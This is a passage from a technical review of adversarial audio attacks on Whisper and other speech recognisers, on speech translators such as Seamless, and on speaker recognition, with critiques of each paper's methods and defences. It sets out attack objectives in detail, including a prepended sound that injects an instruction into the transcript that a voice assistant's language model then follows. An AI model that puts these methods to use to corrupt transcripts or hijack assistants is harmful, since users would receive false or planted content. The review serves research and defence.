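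The targeted attack needed one change to Carlini and Wagner's method. The first token of the target was especially hard to produce, so Olivier and Raj gave it twice the weight of the others:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big(2\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{L} \ell_i\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of target tokens and $\ell_i$ is the loss for token $i$.

They suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. Across all the models, the attack produced the target in 60 of 68 attempts on English-only versions and 61 of 85 on multilingual ones. This fits the suggestion, but every model was tested on the same 17 recordings. The success rates for the largest models are also somewhat inflated. The researchers say they counted only examples with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the averages they report for the multilingual medium and large models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so they can't have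 applied this rule throughout.

Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection. Unless the user specifies a language, the model first identifies it from the audio and then transcribes in that language. Changing the detected language is much easier than changing the transcribed sentence, because the model picks the language from a fixed list. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 optimisation steps to do this at a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, compared with up to 2,000 steps to produce a target sentence.

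They made Whisper medium identify recordings in seven languages as English, Tagalog or Serbian. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the real language and the false one. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the error rate reached 75% or more in some cases. It rose less for English and Italian, by 16 to 60 percentage points where the false language differed from the real one.

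Olivier and Raj computed a universal version of this attack, a single 30-second perturbation, from 70 sentences. It increased the error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested, at a signal-to-noise ratio of almost 40 dB. An operator who knows which language to expect can specify it, which skips the language detection step and should block attacks through that step.

Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise may still help a defender, who can add random noise to the input to mask the adversarial noise. In a brief test on Whisper base, this lowered the error rate under a 35 dB attack from 90% to 36% but raised the rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

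All of these attacks altered audio files, and all except the universal one required a new computation for each recording. Olivier and Raj considered attacks on live speech not yet feasible.

### A sound that ends the transcript

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) came much closer to an attack on live speech. It computed a single 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output nothing when placed before almost any utterance. Because the sound ends before the speech begins, the attacker doesn't have to align it with the words.

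The attack exploits Whisper's end-of-text token, which marks the end of a transcript. This token is in the same vocabulary as the pieces of words, so the decoder can choose it at any step. If the decoder chooses it at the first step, the transcript is empty, so the attacker needs to control only one token. Silencing a CTC model requires much more control, because the blank or the space has to be the most likely symbol in every frame.

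Let $s$ be the prepended segment, $s \oplus x$ the segment followed by the speech, and $c$ the prompt tokens that tell Whisper what to do. The objective is

$$\underset{s}{\text{maximise}}\;\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end of text} \mid s \oplus x^{(j)},\, c\big) \quad \text{such that } \max_i |s_i| \le 0.02$$

where 1 is the largest amplitude that a file can hold. In practice, the optimiser minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which directs most of its effort to recordings that still resist. Suppose the probabilities for three recordings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their contributions to the sum are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30. Doubling the last probability to 0.2 reduces the sum by 0.69, while raising the first to certainty would save only 0.11.

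Raina and colleagues computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, using 2,864 audiobook recordings. The segments muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of 2,939 new recordings. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The segments also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short recordings by volunteers, where the lowest success rate was 92.4%.

The attack failed mostly on long utterances. Without the attack, the recordings it failed to mute on Whisper medium produced 43 words on average, compared with 17 for the others. Even when it failed, the attack shortened the transcript to 25 words, mainly by removing words rather than changing them. The researchers also used gradients to measure how sensitive the first token was to each part of the audio. When the attack succeeded, the gradient for the attack segment was more than 20 times as large as the gradient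 for the speech. When it failed, the segment's gradient was much smaller, and in five of the eight models the speech had the larger gradient.

The results were less consistent when Raina and colleagues tested the segments they had computed for transcription on the multilingual models translating speech into English. The segment for Whisper tiny still muted at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but the one for Whisper medium muted only 11% to 51%. The test changed both the task and the language of the speech, so either change could have weakened the attack. A later segment of the same kind switches Whisper from transcription to translation instead of muting it.

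No segment worked on a Whisper model other than the one it was made for. Raina and colleagues argue that this is because the end-of-text token has no sound. Different models learn similar representations of a word such as "boy" from recordings of people saying it, but nobody pronounces the end of a text. To test this idea, they compared the token's position relative to ordinary words in each model's internal vocabulary. The position varied more than that of a typical word between most of the English-only models. By their own threshold, though, four of the six pairs of multilingual models were similar enough for a shared segment to exist. Segments didn't transfer between those pairs either, so the explanation, though plausible, doesn't predict where transfer fails.

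Optimising on several models at once helped only partly. A segment computed on the English-only tiny, base and small models muted tiny in 98% of cases and base in 99%, but never muted small. A defender could therefore transcribe each recording with several models and compare the results, though this would take several times as much computation.

Raina and colleagues describe the segment as imperceptible because it is short and quiet, but they didn't test it on listeners. It resembles static, and because it comes before the speech, the speech can't mask it as it would a perturbation made with psychoacoustic masking. People may well hear the half second of faint hiss and not care about it.

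### Adding a sentence or replacing the transcript

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, a preprint, use a prepended segment to make a recogniser write chosen words. Their attack can add a cue before the real transcript or replace the transcript entirely. To add a cue $p$, they use the recogniser's own transcript of the clean speech, $f(x)$, as part of the target:

$$\underset{s}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell\big(s \oplus x^{(j)},\; p \,\|\, f(x^{(j)})\big)$$

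The symbol $\|$ joins two texts. If the speaker asks for the capital of the United States and the cue is "Give me a wrong answer", the target is the cue followed by the question. Leaving the question intact makes the result look natural, and a language model that receives the transcript may follow the added instruction. To replace the transcript, the attacker uses only their own sentence as the target. The decoder must output that sentence and then the end-of-text token, which stops it before it transcribes the real speech.

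Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested 13 open models from four families: Wav2Vec2, Whisper, and two versions of Omnilingual ASR, one with CTC and one with a language-model decoder. They computed a new segment for every model.

| | Adding a cue | Replacing the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for success | Transcript begins with the cue | Whole transcript matches the target exactly |
| Length of the segment | 1–1.5 seconds | 1.75–3 seconds |
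| Models tested with files | 13 | 8, none of them CTC |
| Average success with files | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| Models tested through a loudspeaker | 3 | 2 |
| Distance from loudspeaker to laptop, indoors | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| Average success through a loudspeaker | 91.5% | 89.5% |

The 93.4% figure doesn't quite match the eight models' individual results, which average 94.4%. The lowest is 84%, for Whisper large-v3, which also needed the longest segment.

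Adding a cue worked on both types of model, but it changed more of the remaining words in Whisper models (10% to 21%) than in CTC and Omnilingual models (1% to 4%). This fits the way the models work. A CTC model outputs the cue in the frames that contain the segment and transcribes the rest largely as normal, while Whisper's decoder bases every later word on the cue as well as the sound. The same difference makes replacing a transcript harder with CTC, because a short sound at the start has little influence on frames several seconds later.

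The researchers also tried an untargeted attack, in which the segment pushes the encoder's internal representation as far as possible from the one for clean speech. It raised the average word error rate across eight models to 118%. The rate for the six Whisper models was between 99.7% and 103%. An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%, so the attack may be making Whisper output nothing, but the paper doesn't separate missing words from wrong ones.

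For the tests with a loudspeaker, Liu, Innuganti and Yan optimised each segment over recorded room responses and random noise, with up to two seconds of silence on either side. They started from a phone notification tone or a car horn and penalised departures from it, so that the result would sound like an everyday noise. They played the segments in an office, a small flat and a car. Adding a cue worked in 84% to 95% of plays indoors. In a car moving at 40 to 50 miles per hour, it worked in 77% to 83%, and replacing the transcript worked in 73%. Five of the seven results in the table's second average came from one model.

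The attack segments only partly passed for everyday sounds. Twenty people rated the naturalness of the segments and of genuine everyday sounds from 1 to 5. The genuine sounds scored 4.1 and the segments between 2.4 and 2.9, even though the researchers had told participants that all the clips were normal recordings. The researchers didn't ask whether participants heard words.

The attack is "synchronization-free", as the researchers call it, in that the attacker doesn't need to match individual samples, but timing still matters. In a test with five people talking freely, the loudspeaker played the segment as they started to speak or when they paused. An attacker in the same room could do this by listening. A segment played mid-sentence would be mixed with speech, and the paper doesn't report how well the attack works then.

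Two demonstrations show possible consequences of an altered transcript. An open-source voice assistant transcribed the adversarial segment as the cue about a wrong answer and named Albuquerque as the capital of the United States. A note-taking program recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled, although nobody had said so. During the first demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same conversation without the cue. Liu, Innuganti and Yan take this to confirm that the segment doesn't sound like a spoken command. It also suggests that the segment, which was computed for Whisper, didn't transfer to Zoom's recogniser.

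The researchers observed informally that steady noise hardly affected the attack, as expected, since the optimisation included such noise, but that short clicks or claps over the segment noticeably reduced its success. They give no figures for either. As defences, they suggest looking for the same opening sound in many recordings, since the attacker reuses it, and comparing the outputs of a CTC decoder and an encoder-decoder model. They didn't test the attack on closed commercial recognisers, in languages other than English or against a defence built to stop it. They also didn't report how it performs indoors with the loudspeaker more than 20 centimetres away.

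### Fooling speech and speaker recognition together

Some voice-controlled devices check who is speaking as well as what they say. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, looked for one universal perturbation that attacks both checks. They minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\underset{\delta}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \ell_{\text{words}} + \lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{speaker}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{masking}} \quad \text{such that } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

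The first two terms pull the output towards a chosen text and a chosen person. The third penalises energy above the masking threshold.

Before combining the tasks, the researchers checked whether they conflict by comparing the gradients of the two recognition losses. The gradients were nearly at right angles, so a step that helps with one task should barely affect the other. But unrelated directions in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this result shows little more than that the tasks do not directly oppose each other, and the attack's performance is better evidence of whether they conflict.

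The perturbation was optimised on Whisper small and three speaker recognisers. It made all six speaker recognisers tested, including three not used in the optimisation, identify at least 99.9% of recordings as the chosen person. It also garbled every transcript from Whisper small and DeepSpeech2, and 60% to 84% of those from three commercial services.

These results don't show that the attacks could break into a voice-controlled device. The speaker recognisers had to pick one of 81 enrolled people, whereas a device that verifies its owner can reject everybody. The attack on the transcript was optimised to produce a particular sentence, but it counted as successful if the character error rate was at least 50%. A device could therefore accept the speaker but receive a garbled command, and it would not do what the attacker wanted. Sun and colleagues also measured the two success rates on different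 sets of recordings, so the results don't show how often both attacks worked on the same recording.

The perturbation was clearly audible. Its signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so it had about five times as much energy as the speech, and a program that estimates audio quality rated the resulting audio 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The masking penalty improved that score by less than 0.01. Most of the noise served to disrupt the transcript. Without the loss term for the words, the signal-to-noise ratio rose to 3.3 dB. An earlier attack on speaker recognition alone had a ratio of 21.7 dB.

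### Guessing what the speaker will say

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses the start of an utterance to disrupt what comes next. It falls between universal perturbations, which don't depend on what the speaker says, and attacks that use the finished recording. The attack transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and a language model (Llama 3 8B) predicts the next words. A small network then uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to generate a perturbation for the following three seconds. The attack is untargeted, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB.

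The researchers report that the attack raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec2 recogniser from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate for an earlier attack that used only sound. That figure assumes no delay between listening and attacking, but the whole process takes about 0.6 seconds. The table gives averages over the four listening times, calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Attack | No delay | Delays of 0.5 and 1 second |
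|---|---|---|
| Sound, transcript and predicted words | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| Same network, sound only | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.1% |

With a realistic delay, the text adds only about 2.5 percentage points.

It is also doubtful that correct predictions explain the improvement. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predictions with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming speech, which should be more useful than any guess, the attack without a delay got weaker. They conclude that having text as an input helps even if it doesn't match what the person says. Their attack also outperformed a conventional one that had access to the complete recording. An attacker with the complete recording should do at least as well as one who has to guess, so the conventional attack was probably far from the best possible.

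Perturbations computed on Wav2Vec2 transferred fairly well to HuBERT, another CTC model with self-supervised pretraining, raising its word error rate to 19%. They had almost no effect on Whisper small, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to correct recognition errors, while a CTC model classifies each frame from the sound. They didn't test this, and Whisper also differs in its training data and audio features.

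If the decoder's knowledge of language does protect Whisper, it seems to do so only against perturbations computed on other models. Olivier and Raj computed theirs on Whisper small itself and raised its error rate to 61.5% with noise that was, relative to the speech, a hundred times weaker than the noise Xie and colleagues used. In the attacks with prepended segments, the decoder's dependence on earlier tokens helps the attacker, because once the attacker controls the first tokens, the model's own predictions help complete the false transcript.

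## Attacks on speech translation

Like Whisper, the translation models Seamless and NVIDIA's Canary use prompt tokens to set the task, the output language or both. An attacker who can change only the audio may still make the model write in the wrong language or translate a sentence that nobody said.

### Making Whisper translate when told to transcribe

The segments in *Muting Whisper* only had to control one token. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, computed a prepended segment with a more ambitious aim. It makes Whisper translate foreign speech into English although the operator has set it to transcribe. In the notation of the muting attack, they solve

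$$\underset{s}{\text{maximise}}\;\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y^{(j)}_{\text{translate}} \mid s \oplus x^{(j)},\, \text{transcribe}\big) \quad \text{such that } \max_i |s_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $y^{(j)}_{\text{translate}}$ is the English text that Whisper outputs for recording $j$ when set to translate. The target is different for every recording, and the attacker needs no human translations. The attack can only bring out an ability that the model already has. Raina and Gales left out the smaller Whisper models because those models translate poorly.

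They tested Whisper medium on French sentences and used a language-identification program to estimate the probability that the output was English. They also computed BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its word sequences with those in a reference translation.

| Whisper's setting and attack | Peak limit | Length | Average probability of English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
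| Transcribe, no attack | – | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe, weak segment | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe, medium segment | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe, strong segment | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate, no attack | – | – | 100% | 17.4 |

The attack worked either completely or not at all on nearly every clip, which the averages don't show. With the weak segment, about 43% of the clips came out in English and the rest stayed in French, with hardly any mixtures. A stronger segment switched more clips. Mixtures are probably rare because each word depends on the ones before it, so a text that begins in English tends to continue in English.

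The strong segment's peak limit of 2.0 would allow sound at full volume throughout, since audio samples normally run from −1 to 1. An ordinary 16-bit file couldn't store the values between 1 and 2, and Raina and Gales don't report how loud the finished segment was. The 98.2% result therefore shows that five seconds of possibly very loud sound can override the setting. The weak segment is better evidence for a discreet attack. It switched fewer than half of the clips, whereas the muting segments, which had the same length and peak limit, silenced nearly all of them.

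Strong segments for German, Russian and Korean speech also produced English more than 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than Whisper's usual ones. For German, BLEU was 13.0, compared with 18.9 in the normal translation mode. Inserted words caused much of the drop in quality. In 167 of the Russian clips, the translation began with "however, it is clear", a phrase that appeared in only one translation without the attack. Raina and Gales suggest that the optimiser had sometimes found a sound that Whisper recognises as words. *GhostPrefix* later produced such sounds deliberately.

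### Planting a sentence in several languages at once

Switching the task mostly preserves the speaker's meaning, but in their 2025 attack on translation models, Liu and colleagues tried to replace it with an insult. Their main target was Seamless Large, which doesn't require the input language to be specified. The model receives the token for the output language only at the decoder, so a perturbation that changes the encoder's internal representations affects the translation into every language.

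The attack uses this by optimising for several output languages together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{l \in A}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M_l} -\log P\big(t^{\,l}_m \mid z^{\,l}_{<m},\, h(x+\delta),\, l\big)$$

$A$ is the set of languages the attacker optimises for, $t^{\,l}$ is the target sentence translated into language $l$, $M_l$ is its length in tokens, $h$ is the encoder's output, and $z^{\,l}_{<m}$ are the tokens before position $m$. Suppose the target has two tokens in English, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two in German, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. English contributes 0.33 to the sum and German 1.90, so the optimisation mostly raises the German probabilities.

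Liu and colleagues call this "teacher forcing", which means giving the decoder the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have predicted. Their formula and pseudocode instead use the tokens that the model predicts. Say the target is "Are you insane?" and the model's translation currently starts with "The". Teacher forcing would compute the probability of "you" after "Are", but the published version computes it after "The", and the attacker has no use for "The you". The two methods agree here once the model itself predicts "Are". Real teacher forcing suits the purpose better, because the attack needs each target token to be the most probable one after the target tokens before it. The notation may just be a slip, and the program may use real teacher forcing.

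At each step, the method squeezes the perturbation so that no sample exceeds a cap $\epsilon$, by default 0.1. It then removes everything outside the band from 1 to 4 kHz to avoid very high and very low sounds and to make the perturbation generalise better. Yakura and Sakuma had used the same band to help their attack survive playback.

The attacker can also reword the target. Seamless accepts text as well as speech, so Liu and colleagues had it translate each insult repeatedly between languages and kept the version that appeared most often. "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you." became "You should be ashamed." Two of the five targets didn't change. It was easier to make Seamless produce the reworded sentences, especially in languages that the attack hadn't optimised for. But the attacker loses some control over the meaning. "You make me sick." became "You made me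 sick.", which could refer to catching a cold.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to plant five insults in each of 12 recordings, two per language in six languages, for a total of 60 attempts. The table gives the number that succeeded at the default cap, without rewording. The researchers did not optimise any of the attacks for Italian or Spanish.

| Optimised for | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
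|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |

An attack made for English alone planted the insult in 14 Italian and 22 Spanish translations. Adding three more languages to the objective raised these numbers to 53 and 55. A person who uploaded one altered soundtrack could therefore plant the insult in subtitles in languages they had not targeted.

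### Why extra languages help

Liu and colleagues explain this by a shared meaning space, in which Seamless gives sentences with the same meaning similar internal representations, whatever the language. On their account, an attack optimised for English alone may reach a point that the decoder translates as the insult only when the output is English. Each added language moves the representation closer to the centre of the region for that meaning, where the decoder translates it the same way into all languages.

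Some of the results fit this well. Adding Mandarin raised the number of successful Italian cases from 14 to 34. The two languages share almost no vocabulary, so similar words can't explain the gain. Loudness can't either, because an English-only attack with a cap five times as high succeeded in only 17 Italian and 22 Spanish cases.

The optimiser's stopping rule could also explain this. In the published algorithm, an attack stops as soon as all its target translations match. An English-only attack can stop when the English target is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, while a four-language attack has to continue until all four match. The longer run might produce a more robust perturbation that also works in Italian.

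The extra languages also made the attack more successful in English. The English count rose from 52 to 58 at the default cap and from 32 to 47 at a cap of 0.01. On Canary, it rose from 4 of 10 to 10 of 10. This is odd, because adding requirements can't in principle make a problem easier. The failed English-only attacks hadn't stopped early either, because the algorithm's stopping rule makes an unsuccessful attack use all its steps. The other languages must have helped the optimiser, perhaps by supplying a useful gradient where the English loss was nearly flat.

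That kind of help could occur with or without a shared meaning space. A fairer test would compare the four-language attack with an English-only attack that runs just as long and targets several English paraphrases. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they infer the meaning space from the translations without measuring the encoder's representations.

They also say that success depends on the output language but hardly on the language of the recording, which they attribute to the same language-independent space. Their results don't show this. When they optimised for one output language at a time at the default cap, successes ranged from 41 of 60 for German output to 57 for French. The range was nearly as wide when grouped by the language of the recording, from 44 for Spanish to 56 for Italian. At the lowest cap, it was wider by recording language (25 to 43) than by output language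 (30 to 42). However, there were only two recordings per language, so the differences between recording languages may come from the individual recordings.

There is some separate evidence for shared representations, though between text and speech instead of between languages. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) attacked translation models with speech whose word endings were wrong, the kind of variation that non-native speakers and dialects produce, and the models translated it poorly. Training on altered text, without any altered speech, improved the translation of such speech by more than 3 BLEU points on average over four language pairs. For this to work, a model has to process text and speech in partly the same way. Unlike Liu and colleagues' attack, this one changes what a person would hear.

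### Music that translates as an insult

Seamless sometimes translates instrumental music into sentences. Liu and colleagues used this to create an attack that needs no speech recording. *CommanderSong* hid commands in existing pop songs, whereas in this attack the attacker steers a generator that composes the music.

The generator is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise $\omega_T$ and removes the noise step by step until it has a piece of music $\omega_0$. A text prompt, a chord sequence and a beat guide each step, and small networks called encoders turn the chords and the beat into numbers that the generator can use. The attacker leaves the main generator and the prompt unchanged and optimises the starting noise and the parameters $\theta_c$ and $\theta_b$ of the chord and beat encoders:

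$$\underset{\omega_T,\,\theta_c,\,\theta_b}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}\big(\omega_0(\omega_T, \theta_c, \theta_b)\big) + \mathrm{KL}(\omega_T)$$

The last term keeps the starting noise close to the ordinary random noise that the generator normally takes as input. Without it, the output might stop sounding like music. Because the result doesn't have to resemble any particular recording, the attack needs no cap on loudness.

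Seamless was less confident about music than about speech, which made the optimisation unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the loss for the target tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean score of the target tokens}$$

The scores are the decoder's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. The additional term keeps rewarding higher scores for the target, so that the target scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

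With ten target sentences per language, the music produced the right meaning for 9 sentences in English, 10 in Mandarin, 8 in German, 8 in French, 9 in Spanish and 6 in Italian. Music optimised only for English succeeded for 7 of 10 sentences in Italian, one more than music optimised for Italian, which shows how much chance can affect results from only ten sentences. Music optimised for English, Mandarin, German and French succeeded for 9 of 10 sentences in Italian and all 10 in Spanish. The attack also worked with classical and orchestral prompts instead of the default techno.

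To prepare the music for playback, the researchers mixed in recorded speech, room echoes and faint noise during optimisation. They then played it from a consumer loudspeaker 50 centimetres from a microphone and a phone, in a room of about 4.4 by 2.4 metres. The attack succeeded in 53% of plays against Seamless and 59% against Canary. Success rates for individual languages and devices ranged from 25 to 47 out of 60. Each set of 60 plays repeated only six pieces of music, so these rates are more uncertain than rates from 60 independent plays would be. The paper describes a scenario in which the music is played at an international conference, but it gives no results for music played while people talk.

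### How audible and how exact the attacks are

The perturbations are perceptible, although Liu and colleagues call them "imperceptible" in their abstract. At the default cap, the altered speech had a PESQ score of about 1.4, on a scale that goes up to 4.5. Szurley and Kolter's attacks on DeepSpeech had scored 3.3 even without masking. If the recordings use the normal range from −1 to 1, a cap of 0.1 allows a sample to change by about 3,277 on the 16-bit scale, roughly 16% of the peak amplitude in speech that reaches 20,000. With a cap of 0.01, the PESQ score was still only about 2.3, and the English-only attack succeeded in 32 of 60 cases.

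PESQ scores don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that their perturbations sound better than random noise of the same strength. The two scored about the same at the default cap, and at a cap of 0.01 the random noise scored higher, at around 2.6. Twenty listeners did prefer the perturbations, but their rating scale mainly measured how clear the speech was. It assigned 3 points out of 5 to speech that is merely understandable, so a recording with obvious noise could get that score.

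The music needs a different standard because everybody can hear it. The paper treats its high ratings as evidence of imperceptibility, but they only show that people found the music pleasant enough. The standard should be whether listeners can hear the hidden sentence. That seems unlikely, since the generator never starts from speech, but the listening test didn't measure it.

The definition of success is also looser here than in most work on recognisers. Liu and colleagues reasonably reject the word error rate for translation because different wordings, such as "Shame on you" and "You should be ashamed of yourself", can mean the same thing. They instead use one program to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning and another to estimate whether one sentence implies the other. ChatGPT-4 wrote six paraphrases of each target, and the lowest score among them became the threshold that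 an attack had to reach.

A single odd paraphrase can make that threshold very low. In one group of ten attacks, five counted as successes even though the average implication score for all ten was 0.11. Those five averaged at most 0.22, whereas "You revolt me" scores 0.42 against "You make me sick". A rough match may be enough for an attacker who wants to plant an insult. The measure would be less suitable for a planted price or date, because a sentence can be very similar to the target and still get that detail wrong.

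The five target sentences used for perturbations are all common rebukes of three to seven words. A decoder has probably seen many similar sentences in its training data, so making it output a longer or more unusual message could be harder. The tests did not include such targets.

All the attacks also required access to the model's parameters. At the default cap, the method succeeded in 49 to 57 of 60 cases on four versions of Seamless. The researchers present this as generalisation, but they seem to have computed new perturbations for each model, so the result doesn't show whether a perturbation made for one model works on another. The video platforms they mention as possible targets don't necessarily use any of these models.

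They also processed the altered audio in several ways before translating it into English. Quantisation to 8 bits, which rounds every sample to one of 256 levels, was the most effective.

| Processing | Perturbed speech, successes of 60 | Music, successes of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 9 |
| Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 64 dB | 45 | 7 |
| Removing frequencies above 6 kHz | 35 | 8 |
| MP3 compression at 64 kbit/s | 27 | 8 |
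| Resampling to 12,000 samples per second | 21 | 4 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 12 | 4 |

Surprisingly, the 6 kHz filter made a third of the successful attacks fail. It barely changes the perturbation, which lies between 1 and 4 kHz, and removes only a little of the speech. The perturbations evidently depend on fine details of the recording, and an online service that compresses its uploads would unintentionally stop many of them.

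Quantisation stopped the planted sentence but didn't restore the original translation. Average similarity to the original was 0.14 after quantisation, while unrelated sentences in the researchers' examples scored 0.05 and 0.09, so the victim would mostly get a sentence that was neither the planted one nor the original. Liu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who anticipates quantisation and includes it in the optimisation.

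### Making a translator stop translating

*When Translators Refuse to Translate* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) presents an attack that makes Seamless transcribe English speech when the user has asked for a German translation. This reverses Raina and Gales's attack, which made a model translate speech it had been asked to transcribe.

Wu and colleagues had noticed that the model still gives relatively high scores to words in the original language when it translates. In a test of translation from English to French, the right French token had an average score of 15.1. The English token that the model would have written as a transcript scored 7.4, and the average over the vocabulary was 1.1. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference in their scores, so with these averages the English token would be about 2,200 times less probable than the French one but more than 500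 times as probable as a token with an average score. An attacker therefore has to raise the score of "Hello" much less than that of an unrelated word. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training on both transcription and translation, and to training texts that leave some foreign words untranslated.

The attack makes the model's predictions resemble those it would make if the user had asked for a transcript:

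$$\underset{\delta}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{t}\sum_{k} \log(1 - w_{k,t})$$

$Q_t$ is the distribution over the next token when the language token is set to English, and $P_t$ is the distribution under attack when it is set to German. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are equal. In the other term, $w_{k,t}$ is the weight that part $k$ of the decoder gives to the language token, so minimising it makes the decoder attend less to that token. The full objective also has terms that limit the loudness of the perturbation.

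By default, the attack optimises only the first five tokens. Even with a single token, it succeeded 88.5% of the time, which supports the idea that a text tends to continue in the language it starts in. One failed attack produced "Tom and Jerry est une série comique d'animation." A name can be followed by text in either language, so the decoder switched to French, as instructed, after the first three words. The additional attention term was meant to prevent such cases, but together with the KL loss it raised the average success rate only from 90.8% to 93.5%.

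Wu and colleagues report 87.5% success with a perturbation budget of 0.001, but this budget limits only how much the optimiser can change a clip of background music that the attacker adds to the speech. The clip starts with an amplitude of 0.1, about a hundred times the budget, though the music may be unobtrusive in a video. Thirty listeners rated the quality of the altered recordings 3.18 out of 5 at a budget of 0.01, compared with 3.62 for the originals.

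The researchers motivate the attack by arguing that changing the meaning of a translation is difficult. In a preliminary test, they perturbed 1,000 recordings until the first token of the translation changed, and the meaning mostly survived. For example, "Does your arm hurt you?" became "Is your arm hurting?" But this test was untargeted and stopped at the first different token, so it wasn't designed to change the meaning. Planting insults succeeded in about half the cases at the same cap of 0.01. Making a model translate into the wrong language may well be easier than changing the meaning of its translation, but this test doesn't establish that.

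After 8-bit quantisation of the audio, 84% of the untranslation attacks still worked, compared with fewer than a quarter of the planted insults that had worked before it. A diffusion model that tries to rebuild the clean recording left only 15% of the untranslation attacks working, but it took 39 seconds to process an average clip of 7.5 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also made a universal version of the attack, which uses the same added audio for every recording. Mixing one perturbation into arbitrary speech never worked, so they appended a one-second sound to the end instead. This sound can change even the start of the translation because the encoder processes the whole recording before the decoder outputs its first word. The sound computed on the most varied data worked on 73% to 90% of recordings, depending on the dataset.

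An attacker in the same room would only have to play the segment after the speaker finished. In a meeting room, with the attacker's phone a metre from the speaker, the segment succeeded in 40% of trials at 70 dB, 10% at 60 dB and none at 50 dB. People were speaking at around 60 dB, so the segment had to be clearly louder than the speech to reach even 40%. The researchers hadn't optimised it for playback. A system that starts translating before the speaker has finished would presumably also be harder to attack this way, since it can't change words it has already shown.

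### Planted sentences in a cascade

In a cascade, an attacker can use the methods for speech recognisers unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to optimise for several languages, because the service translates one planted sentence in the transcript into each viewer's chosen language. The attacker also doesn't need to know which translation model the service uses.

Research on ordinary errors shows that a cascade depends strongly on its transcript. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) made transcripts better or worse and measured the effect on the translations. The effect was largest for the cascade and much smaller for a model that passes internal features to its translation stage without committing to particular words. Transcript errors also harmed the translations of another model that produces an intermediate transcript, even though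 its developers had trained both stages together.

One misrecognised word can lead to a wrong answer. *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, includes a case in which the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the question-answering model then output "heat" instead of "fungus". Overall, 11.9% of the questions got worse answers with the recogniser's transcripts than with correct ones, while 4.8% got better answers.

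An ordinary recognition error often produces a sentence that makes little sense, which may alert the reader, but a successful attack produces a fluent one. The effect of a near miss is harder to predict, because the translator might correct a misspelt word in the planted sentence, or the misspelling might change the translation into something the attacker didn't intend.

Some cascades try to limit such errors by giving the translator several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts. Combining them improved translation in the experiments in *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025). This might help against an attack if the speaker's real sentence stayed among the candidates, but it probably often wouldn't. Even when Carlini and Wagner's examples failed against beam search, the output was often closer to the planted phrase, so the other candidates may just be variants of that phrase.

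The attacks on Whisper's settings could also affect a cascade. If an attack mutes the transcript, the translator has no text to translate. If a segment switches Whisper from French transcription to English translation, a translator built for French input will receive English text. None of these papers tested how the translator would handle the English text.

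## Attacks on audio deepfake detectors

An audio deepfake detector labels a recording as genuine or synthetic speech. Companies use detectors to protect voice authentication and call centres, and journalists use them to check recordings. Someone who wants a cloned voice to pass as real has to fool the detector as well as the listener. An attacker may also want the detector to label a genuine recording as synthetic so that the speaker can deny what they said, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

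### From recording to score

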